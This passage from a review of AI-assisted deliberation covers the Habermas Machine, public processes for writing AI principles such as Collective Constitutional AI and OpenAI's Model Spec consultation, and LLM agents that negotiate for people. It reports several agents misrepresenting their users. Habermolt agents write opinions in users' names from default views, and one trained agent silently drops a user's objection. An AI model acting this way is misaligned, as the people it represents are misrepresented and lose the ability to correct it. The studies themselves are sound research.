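
When a group disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority grew in 20% to 26%, so people were somewhat more likely to move towards the majority.

The wording of the group statements, by contrast, moved toward the minority. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each opinion and each statement on a scale from "yes" to "no". They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions carried in the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The critiques seem to have given minorities extra influence over the text.

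This measure is rough. The position of people's written opinions on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how they rated their own views. The measure also captures only how far a statement leans towards each side, so a statement on the voting age could lean the right distance towards opponents of lowering it without mentioning any of their reasons.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

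Most participants came from an online research platform. For a separate virtual citizens' assembly, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run such assemblies, recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and used the machine to discuss nine questions. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony.

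Agreement within groups rose about as much as before. There was also some evidence that opinion across the whole assembly moved in one direction on five of the nine questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
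| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for the first two rows and marginal for the others. Views on Brexit didn't change.

The groups deliberated separately, so they may have moved in the same direction because the same arguments persuaded them, or because the machine's statements favoured one side. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how often a group's statements leaned towards a position and how many members moved towards it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test could easily miss a slant present in every group's statements. The article also doesn't compare the assembly with people who considered the same nine questions without the machine.

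### Objections to aiming for consensus

Some critics think agreement is the wrong target. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but argues that a generator of consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality built into the system. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Volpe sees a possible conflict between optimising for consensus and "communicative autonomy", which requires that people can contest how their views are represented.

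Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the designers misread Habermas. For Habermas, people have to be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their positions on one another. But he doesn't require a discussion to end in agreement, and even calls consensus "unattainable". The machine fails unless it produces an agreement, so a group can't conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández also objects that participants only write opinions and evaluate statements, and never have to defend a view to someone who disagrees.

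The developers partly anticipated this in 2024, when they wrote that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process without agreeing with all of it. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues don't name either critic, but they define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could therefore list what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, and leave the disputes to a vote or a negotiation. They add that the machine's statements are only proposals, which people can reject.

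The experiments tested something narrower than that description, though someone could use the machine that way. Participants chose between an initial and a revised statement, with no option to reject both. The predicting model also ranks statements by how much it predicts people will agree with them. If people prefer a text that glosses over a dispute to one that spells it out, the machine will tend to give them the former.

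The developers largely concede the point about direct discussion. They say that keeping people apart reduces social pressure and may make them more honest, but also gives them less chance to develop trust and empathy. AI mediation may also discourage some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, which found that they were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

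### The choice of voting rule

Palomo Hernández also argues that the designers' choices, including their definition of fairness, are political. He calls it utilitarian because a 2022 predecessor of the machine added up the members' predicted levels of agreement. That criticism doesn't apply to the 2024 version, because its Schulze method uses only rankings. The developers point out that adding up scores may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike a statement.

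But his broader point is right. Suppose the predicting model expects five people to rate three statements as follows, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | Schulze method |
| Statement B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | Highest total |
| Statement C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Highest minimum |

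The Schulze method selects A because three of the five people prefer it to each alternative, even though the other two dislike it. The other rules select B or C, and the opinions don't determine which rule to use. The experiments suggest that the machine's statements don't usually neglect minorities this badly, but the voting rule doesn't prevent them from doing so.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the voting rule is adjustable and that designers could choose one that amplifies minority voices. They also note that the simulated vote is fair only if the model predicts everyone's rankings equally well, and it may do worse for people who don't write in standard English. One remedy they suggest is letting people see and correct their predicted rankings.

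Better predictions wouldn't protect the process from people who misstate their views. The developers assume that participants are sincere, and say that people who use the machine repeatedly may learn to manipulate it. The participants in their experiments had little reason to try, because no policy depended on the outcome.

### Using AI to prepare people for a discussion

AI can also help people think before they talk to one another directly. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 people in the US, in 391 groups of three. Each group used text chat to discuss one policy, such as police use of live facial recognition.

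Before the discussions, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without help, and the rest watched an unrelated video. An LLM then scored the discussions for qualities such as justification, respect for counterarguments and efforts to build consensus.

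The table gives the differences in these scores as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| | All groups | Groups with opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot compared with video | 0.31* | 0.38* |
| Chatbot compared with writing | 0.27* | 0.30* |
| Writing compared with video | No detectable difference | 0.08 |

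A *d* of 0.31 means about 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group. The chatbot made no detectable difference in groups whose members all started on the same side.

The same AI model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may have been biased towards the style of argument that the chatbot's questions encouraged. Li and colleagues found the scores reliable when they checked them against a different model and against human ratings of 108 messages.

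The chatbot improved the discussions more clearly than it increased agreement. From start to finish, people's opinions moved by about the same amount in all three conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues don't report whether these three figures differ significantly.

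These groups didn't draft a statement, so the experiment doesn't test the Habermas Machine. But organisers could use the chatbot before a direct discussion and the machine afterwards. This would answer part of Palomo Hernández's objection, because people would have to defend their views to one another before the machine summarised those views.

### Is the statement specific enough for an AI to follow?

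People can endorse the same statement without agreeing on what an AI should do. In the cigarette example, the smoker and the partner might both endorse "The assistant should respect our privacy and keep us informed about things that matter". The smoker could take this to mean that the assistant will keep the secret, and the partner could take it to mean that the assistant will reveal it, so the assistant still wouldn't know which to do.

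The voting rule affects this problem too. A specific commitment gives people more to object to, so a rule that selects the highest minimum tends to favour vague statements. The Schulze method can select a more specific statement if a majority wants it, but the minority may then reject the result. In the table above, C could be the vague statement that nobody minds and A the specific one that two people oppose.

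In small groups, the outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than the human mediators'. But Tessler and colleagues warn that for large groups, maximising endorsement could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

They propose working upwards from small groups instead. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would draft a statement for each table. It would then look for common ground among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But each round of compromise might make the statements even vaguer, and a minority could decide the result. If each statement simply followed a majority of six out of ten, 216 of the thousand residents (6 × 6 × 6) could determine the final one if they sat at the right tables. Assigning people to tables at random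 would make this much less likely.

Zaghouani suggests that each statement include a line naming the value conflicts it leaves unresolved. Besides endorsement, the system would score candidate statements on how well they cover the main viewpoints and whether they omit important criticisms. Someone must decide how much each score counts, so Zaghouani proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits beforehand. Nobody has yet tested this design on a real group. An AI system's operators could at least use the list of unresolved conflicts to see where the statement gives no guidance.

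A household could also start with a more specific question, such as whether the assistant may tell one partner that the other has been smoking. Once everyone endorsed a statement, each member could separately say what it requires in a few new cases. If the smoker and the partner gave different answers, they would need to revise the statement before the assistant relied on it. Tessler and colleagues measured whether people endorsed the statements and how they rated their quality, but don't report this kind of check.

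## Public processes that have written principles for AI models

Three projects asked members of the public how AI models should behave and aimed to turn the answers into text that would govern a model, whereas no policy or machine depended on the statements that people endorsed in the Habermas Machine experiments. Anthropic trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had voted for. The Meaning Alignment Institute mapped which values 500 Americans considered wiser than others. OpenAI used the opinions of about 1,000 people in 19 countries to revise the rules for its models.

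### Collective Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* is a training method from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". An AI model uses these principles to choose the better response in each pair, and the developer trains the new model to produce responses like the chosen ones.

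In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let the public supply the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. They recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative of the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI.
2. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants normally had to cast 30 votes before they could add one.
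3. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
4. The researchers selected the statements with the broadest support, merged those that overlapped, and reworded them as instructions.
5. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same.

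The moderators had some influence over the result. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot, but the stakeholders in Jiminy's smart home disagree about whether to report illegal activity.

To measure breadth of support, Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike. It found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's *group-aware consensus* is the share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second group that agrees. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. Two invented statements show how this differs from counting votes:

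| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 | No |
| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

Statement 1 is more popular overall but fails because too few people in the smaller group support it. Since neither share can exceed 100%, every statement in the constitution needed support from at least 72% of each group.

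*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this "a kind of rule by the majority". The criticism is fair even though the majorities had to be large, because the score protects a minority only if Polis detects it as a group. People with disabilities might care strongly about one statement but vote like everybody else on the rest. Polis would then spread them across both groups, where the others could outvote them on it.

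Huang and colleagues chose the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, and not based on a view about how much agreement is enough. This made the two models easier to compare, but if Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, the public's ideas would have needed more agreement to be included.

Participants never talked to one another. Someone who disliked a statement could vote against it or submit an alternative, but couldn't ask its author what it meant or offer a compromise. Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation could produce a more reflective result. For instance, they could have held a Deliberative Poll on the statements that divided the two groups.

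### What the public asked for, and what the model did

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on being easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. It was also more likely to describe good behaviour than to forbid bad behaviour. Anthropic had drawn on documents such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public's principles seem to be mostly people's own ideas.

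The two models performed about equally well on most tests. The last two rows below show Elo scores, ratings based on which model's responses people preferred.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

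A lead of 22 points means that people would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe this difference as only just significant. (Their table labels the row "harmfulness", but their text treats it as harmlessness.)

The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, and improved comparatively more on disability. It also explained at length why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But on political questions, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants may have wanted that, since people can want a model to be impartial without wanting it to share their politics.

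None of these tests measures whether the model follows its constitution, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A later paper, *C3AI* (2025), noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow specific principles.

The constitution also doesn't set priorities among its principles. The researchers' starting statements included one about putting the needs of marginalised communities first and another about protecting free speech, even when it is offensive or harmful. A person could vote for both, but a model will sometimes have to choose between them. Huang and colleagues left such choices to the model. A home assistant with principles about both privacy and honesty would still have no guidance on which to put first in the case of the secret cigarette.

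### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to record what people mean by their values and which value should guide a model in a given situation. They complain that the Polis method favours vague principles, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities".

They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a choice and cares about for their own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant where they can reconnect with an old friend might look for a place that allows an intimate conversation, which reflects a value. Checking that the restaurant is open is only a practical requirement. Under this definition, people who interpret "honesty" differently hold different values. One person may pay attention to how strong their evidence is, and another to how the listener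 could misunderstand them.

The process works as follows:

1. Each participant picks one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third is about the weapons used by the rioters on January 6.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what the model should consider when it answers. If the participant replies with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about choices they have made or people they admire, and what they or those people paid attention to.
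3. The chatbot summarises the answers on a *values card*, which the participant can edit. The system later merges cards that express the same value.
4. GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another.
5. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority says yes, the *moral graph* gains an arrow from the old value to the new one. The arrow applies only in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

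Here, a new value is "wiser" than an old one if it clarifies what was important about the old value, or balances that value with other important concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old value in that context.

Klingefjord and colleagues then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages. One value beats another when people judge it wiser, and beating a highly ranked value counts for more than beating a low-ranked one, so a single comparison can have a lot of influence. Suppose A beats B and four other values, none of which beats anything, and C beats only A. C can still rank first. Ranking values this way makes sense only if people who think C is wiser than A, and A wiser than B, would also think C wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for this over one such step and say that it needs more research.

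They tried the process with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Almost all (97%) produced a values card, and the median participant took 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, in which following the judgements of wisdom led back to the starting value. However, the graph connected fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of values, so there were few opportunities for a cycle to appear.

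### How close this comes to argument

In the follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, 70.3% said they learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they gained respect for the other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis exercises with similar samples, and the moral graph scored higher on all the questions they considered relevant to legitimacy. They both designed the moral graph and ran the comparison, so an independent replication would be useful.

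In another result, 89% of participants agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position in the final graph. They saw only that value and two of its neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. The result is interesting because many of those who agreed were looking at a value that had beaten their own. The paper's abstract says that these participants thought the final graph was fair, but the result doesn't show that they approved of the whole graph or of the values that came first.

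Of the three projects, the moral graph comes closest to argument over values. Each story gives a reason for preferring one value to another, and participants can reject it. But GPT-4 writes the reasons, with instructions to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and the holder of the losing value has no chance to reply. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to find out how easily a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could show half the participants a story in which somebody moves from value A to value B, and the other half a story with the reverse move. If majorities approved of both, the arrows would depend more on GPT-4's writing than on which value is wiser.

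The method also avoids some disagreements by changing the question. In the study's abortion case, one card is about encouraging the girl to make her own choice, and another is about helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience. A chatbot can do both in one reply even if the people behind the cards disagree about whether abortion is wrong, and it may not need to settle that disagreement. Someone who thinks abortion is murder could object that treating it as the girl's own choice already takes a side. The survey gives some evidence against this worry, since people whose first answers sounded ideological were as likely as the others to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

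Klingefjord and colleagues hope that the process will also bring out expertise without anyone choosing the experts. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. The evidence is thin because it concerns one value on one question, and only 22% of those 60 conversations produced that value.

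Klingefjord and colleagues reject both aggregation and bargaining as ways to reconcile values. They argue that averaging and voting ignore context and hold back moral learning, and that bargaining limits how many people can take part because participants must tell each other which trade-offs they would accept. But their moral graph cannot resolve conflicts in which one side can gain only at the other's expense. For those cases, they suggest separate models for different people or another method such as voting, which the graph was supposed to replace.

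At publication, the researchers had only prompted GPT-4 to look up suitable cards during a conversation. They were still training a model on a larger graph, so the study doesn't show whether people would like how a model built this way behaves.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. It ranges from safety rules that users can't override to default settings for tone. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published in February, reports pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which informed some changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a more complete process.

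Just over 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the US, and all could read English. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their ranking. They didn't read the Model Spec itself. Because they were judging specific behaviour, their answers avoid much of the vagueness of the Polis statements.

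OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. This figure measures agreement with how one model applied the Model Spec, and OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it did so. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

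OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. An AI model suggested changes to the text and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the explanations of millions of people.

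OpenAI's internal review made the final decisions. It considered participants' preferences alongside safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits, and it was less likely to change the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of OpenAI's post, gives details of three proposals:

| Proposal | Participants' view | Decision |
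|---|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic, politician or party, if it doesn't exploit people's characteristics to manipulate them | Not given | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Many in favour | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale targeting of individuals |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | A large share in favour | Deferred until OpenAI has done more work on safeguards, though it already agreed in principle |

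The adopted change made an existing rule clearer. On tailored political content, where many participants wanted something that OpenAI considered dangerous, OpenAI's view prevailed.

OpenAI had a good reason for this decision. Participants ranked responses to one prompt at a time and had no reason to consider what might happen if campaigns sent millions of personalised messages. The people who would receive those messages are stakeholders too. But OpenAI could have put this objection to the participants and asked whether they still wanted the change. Some might have changed their minds, and others might have suggested limits that met the objection. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with them. It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements with one another to future research.

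OpenAI staff still controlled the Model Spec in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, anyone at the company can propose changes, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI lists public feedback among its reasons for changing the document and says it is investing in collective alignment. The Anthropic experiment left open whether a model does what its principles require. OpenAI has released tests of this, which compare its models' behaviour with the Model Spec, and it admits that the models don't yet fully match the text.

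The March post also reports that the staff were pleasantly surprised they could often settle their own disagreements by reaching real consensus, especially when they wrote down the trade-offs precisely. The 2025 participants had no similar opportunity, because they never saw one another's explanations or discussed a draft.

### Whether developers are bound by public input

The three projects gave participants different amounts of influence:

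| | Collective Constitutional AI | Moral graph | OpenAI's collective alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did participants give reasons? | No, they voted and submitted statements | Yes, to a chatbot, which turned them into values cards | Yes, to OpenAI |
| Could they answer one another? | Only by voting or adding a statement | Only by judging GPT-4's stories | No |
| Could anyone refuse the result? | No, only vote against individual statements | No, only edit their own card and reject stories | No, only rank responses low |
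| Did the result bind a developer? | Anthropic trained an experimental model on it | No | No, OpenAI's staff decided |

Huang and colleagues told their participants that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and it did. But training an experimental model is a much smaller commitment than changing a product that millions of people use.

If the participants and OpenAI don't agree on a change, the Model Spec stays as it is, so the existing text is what bargaining theory calls the disagreement point. The participants have nothing to withhold, so OpenAI doesn't need to make concessions. Customers can switch to another company, but someone who objects to how a model treats other people gains little by switching.

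A developer that isn't bound by the results of a public consultation can adopt the suggestions it already liked and present the outcome as more democratic than it is. On the other hand, no one elected these participants. A thousand Americans have no authority over users in other countries, and a majority of users may want something that harms people who weren't consulted. A developer that promised to adopt whatever a sample preferred would have to ignore those harms.

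A more modest commitment might be better. Before the process starts, the developer could promise to adopt any proposal that reaches a stated level of support unless it publishes a specific objection. Participants could then answer the objection or amend the proposal before the developer made the final decision. OpenAI already published its reasons for turning down the proposal on tailored political content, so the main additions would be the promise and the right of reply.

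## AI agents that negotiate or deliberate on people's behalf

A thousand people need far more time to answer one another's objections than to vote. AI agents could save them most of that time. Each agent would find out what one person thinks, argue or bargain with the other agents, and report back. The avatars planned for the Dialogue Jiminy would do this using formal rules from the stakeholders, but most newer designs rely on LLMs, which can work from an ordinary conversation.

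### Training a model to reach agreement

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained an LLM to settle value conflicts by negotiating with a copy of itself. They used a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters and had another LLM write 1,100 dilemmas. The training repeats this loop:

1. The program picks a dilemma and one of 25 pairs of opposing personas. For example, one persona always prefers the cheapest option and the other invests heavily in premium resources.
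2. Two copies of the model each take a persona and negotiate for up to seven turns, with one message from each copy per turn. Training changes only one copy, and the other stays fixed during the negotiation.
3. After each turn, a second LLM judges whether both sides have accepted the same concrete plan. Agreeing to disagree doesn't count, and neither does a vague principle or a grudging surrender.
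4. If they have agreed, the copy in training writes up the plan, and the judge scores it from 0 to 5. If they still haven't agreed after seven turns, the score is 0.
5. The program runs the same negotiation eight times. It then adjusts the model to make the messages from above-average runs more likely and those from below-average runs less likely.

The adjustment depends on how many standard deviations a score lies from the average of the eight runs. Suppose five runs score 4, two score 5 and one fails, scoring 0. The average is 3.75, so a score of 5 is about 0.8 standard deviations above it, while the failure is about 2.5 below. Training therefore discourages the failure much more strongly than it encourages either agreement that scored 5.

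During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also asked a different LLM which of two models had resolved each conflict better, comparing the negotiating model with the original and with a "solo" model trained towards the same goal without negotiating. The first column of results is for models that always chose the most likely next word, and the second is for models that chose partly at random.

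| | Win rate, likeliest words | Win rate, partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating model against original | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| Negotiating model against solo model | 67.7% | 72.8% |
| Solo model against original | 39.8% | 41.8% |

Negotiation practice seems to have helped, though the 57.1% figure is uncertain because its standard deviation over three runs was almost ten points. The solo model was trained on ordinary planning questions instead of dilemmas, so it's also unclear how much of the improvement came from negotiating and how much from training on dilemmas.

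### What the reward leaves out

Agents that fail to reach an agreement here get the lowest score on the scale (the disagreement point, in bargaining terms), so any agreement scores at least as well. This is a strange thing to teach a representative. If two members of a household make opposite absolute demands about recording conversations, agents that represent them faithfully should report that they can't agree. This training would penalise them for it, just as it penalises agents that fail because they negotiate badly.

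The score measures "Collective Agency", a goal the same researchers had proposed earlier, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power to act and the ability to grow. It doesn't measure how well the plan serves either persona, so an agent can drop its persona's objective without penalty if the resulting plan scores well.

One of the published negotiations concerns a therapist whose client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. One agent has to protect confidentiality and the other has to pursue justice for the prisoner. They agree that the therapist should guide the client towards confessing voluntarily. According to the write-up, this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", and the LLM judge preferred this answer to the other models' answers. But the agents settled only the easy version of the case, in which the client agrees to confess and the two values don't conflict.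 If the client refuses, the therapist faces the original dilemma again, with no guidance from the agreement.

No human in the experiment held either value, so nobody could object to this. The personas are one-line instructions, and some are hardly values at all. The pair that agreed least often, with one side wanting a perfectly orderly plan and the other wanting to add randomness or chaos, still agreed 82.5% of the time. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that quick agreement may be premature compromise, and recommend human evaluation and tougher personas based on real stakeholders.

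The scores are also not very reliable. When a stronger LLM rescored 100 of the agreements, the correlation with the original scores was only 0.24, although the stronger model's scores were very consistent between runs (0.93). The stronger model's average score did rise with the original score, so a higher reward still tended to mean a better agreement.

### Habermolt: agents with real users

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each agent represents a real person. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions, joins those for which it considers its notes sufficient, and writes an opinion in the user's name. It also ranks candidate statements for the group and can add one of its own. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, then picks the winner. Discussions have no fixed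 end, so the winner can change whenever an agent joins or a user edits something.

When Low and colleagues analysed the site, it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. To see how much the opinions reflected each user, they measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the measure detects no difference between two texts.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
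|---|---|---|
| From its notes, without consulting the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| The same, but on an agent the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from their notes began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". All but about one of those agents had substantial notes on their users. In general, agents with longer notes wrote slightly more similar opinions. The agents that users ran elsewhere probably used a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar.

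The most likely explanation is that an agent without specific information falls back on its model's default opinion. The comparison is weak because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and because people who send an agent to a particular discussion may hold more distinctive views on it than people whose agents join without being sent. A better test would be to interview the same users on topics their agents had already written about, then compare the opinions written before and after the interview.

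### Statements that are representative or specific

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of turning the opinions from ten deliberations into one statement. Two LLM judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, rated the results for representativeness and actionability. For representativeness, each judge decided whether the statement being tested or a plain summary by a single LLM better suited each agent's user. For actionability, the judges scored each statement from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

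| | Representative (OpenAI judge; Anthropic judge) | Actionable (OpenAI judge; Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's method | 0.62; 0.93 | 2.2; 1.5 |
| Plain summary | 0.50; 0.50 | 1.8; 1.4 |
| Summary with instructions to be specific | 0.26; 0.87 | 3.9; 2.9 |

They conclude that making a statement actionable conflicts with making it representative, because a statement that names who must do what, and by when, will lose some supporters. The OpenAI judge's ratings clearly support this. The Anthropic judge, however, rated the specific summary much more actionable than Habermolt's statement and almost as representative. The conflict is plausible, but its size depends heavily on which model judges the statements, and no users rated them.

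Both judges scored Habermolt's winning statements around 2 or below, meaning that the statements gave at most a direction without specifics. Such a statement would give a home assistant no more guidance than a promise to "respect our privacy", so a group would need a further step to turn it into rules.

### Users rarely check their agents

Habermolt lets users edit everything their agents produce, and sends them a weekly email about the recent action that an LLM considers most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The data don't show whether the other 83 were satisfied or never looked, so the site's agreements rest largely on positions that users haven't confirmed.

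Correcting an agent usually updates its notes, which affects what it writes later. Opinions it has already submitted in other discussions stay the same unless the user finds and changes each one, so more active agents can leave more errors uncorrected.

The site also doesn't record why someone makes a change. The group's earlier agreement was based on a mistake if the agent was wrong about its user, but it may have been sound at the time if the user has since changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which of these happened.

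### What makes a representative faithful

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging an agent by results. The agent is faithful if the process leads to an outcome as good for its user as if the user had taken part. Requiring it to copy the user's wording would be stricter than necessary, because style often makes no difference to the result, but also too lax, because small differences can add up over several rounds. The formal measure is the largest gap in expected payoffs between the real people and their agents, across all the decision procedures under consideration.

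Jarrett and colleagues tested this with data from 1,662 sessions of the Habermas Machine experiments. They trained LLMs on people's critiques of the draft statements in most of these sessions, then replaced the critiques in the remaining sessions with ones the models wrote. A separate model predicted how much each participant would agree with the revised statement.

Predicted agreement dropped significantly with untrained agents but little or not at all with trained ones, even when agents wrote every critique in the group. This is encouraging, but the agents had an easy job because each started from an opinion its user had written on the question under discussion. Habermolt's agents usually lack such an opinion. The researchers also didn't ask the participants whether they accepted the new statements.

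The definition also has a loophole, because an agent that leaves out a person's views can still pass the test if the mediator takes little notice of individual critiques. One participant thought that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad, but a small trained agent wrote in his place only that the draft captured the nuances well. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques. If a procedure ignores its participants, any representative will lead to the same outcome, so the test is informative only if the procedure responds to what people say. Jarrett and colleagues intended their agents for simulations and did not propose them as substitutes for people.

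### Whose agent has more influence

Agents can also distort an outcome if some are more persuasive than others. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which agents representing simulated people divided a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. They measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one its simulated person preferred.

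Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Speaking later in the discussion also helped, as did stating preferences in numbers, though exaggerating those numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Arguing more analytically made no significant difference. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least.

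In the bargaining example, Tom got a better deal on the shared robot because he could afford to rent his own. When AI agents negotiate for people, a person could gain influence by paying for a better agent or by knowing how to instruct it. Organisers could reduce this advantage by giving everyone the same model, limiting the length of messages and changing the speaking order, but all the agents would then share that model's tendencies.

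Anthis and colleagues also had 746 people try three ways of contributing to a budget. In the first, they joined a discussion themselves. In the second, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves. Agents came second, and closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the other two methods and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The other members of every discussion were AI agents playing invented people, so the study doesn't show whether people would accept a deal that agents had made with their real neighbours.

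### Agents agree more easily than people

Anthis and colleagues turned to budgets only because their first experiment produced so little disagreement. In that experiment, agents drafted policies in ordinary prose for governing large groups of AI agents, and all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. Broad wording probably contributed to this, but agents also agree too readily on questions with precise answers.

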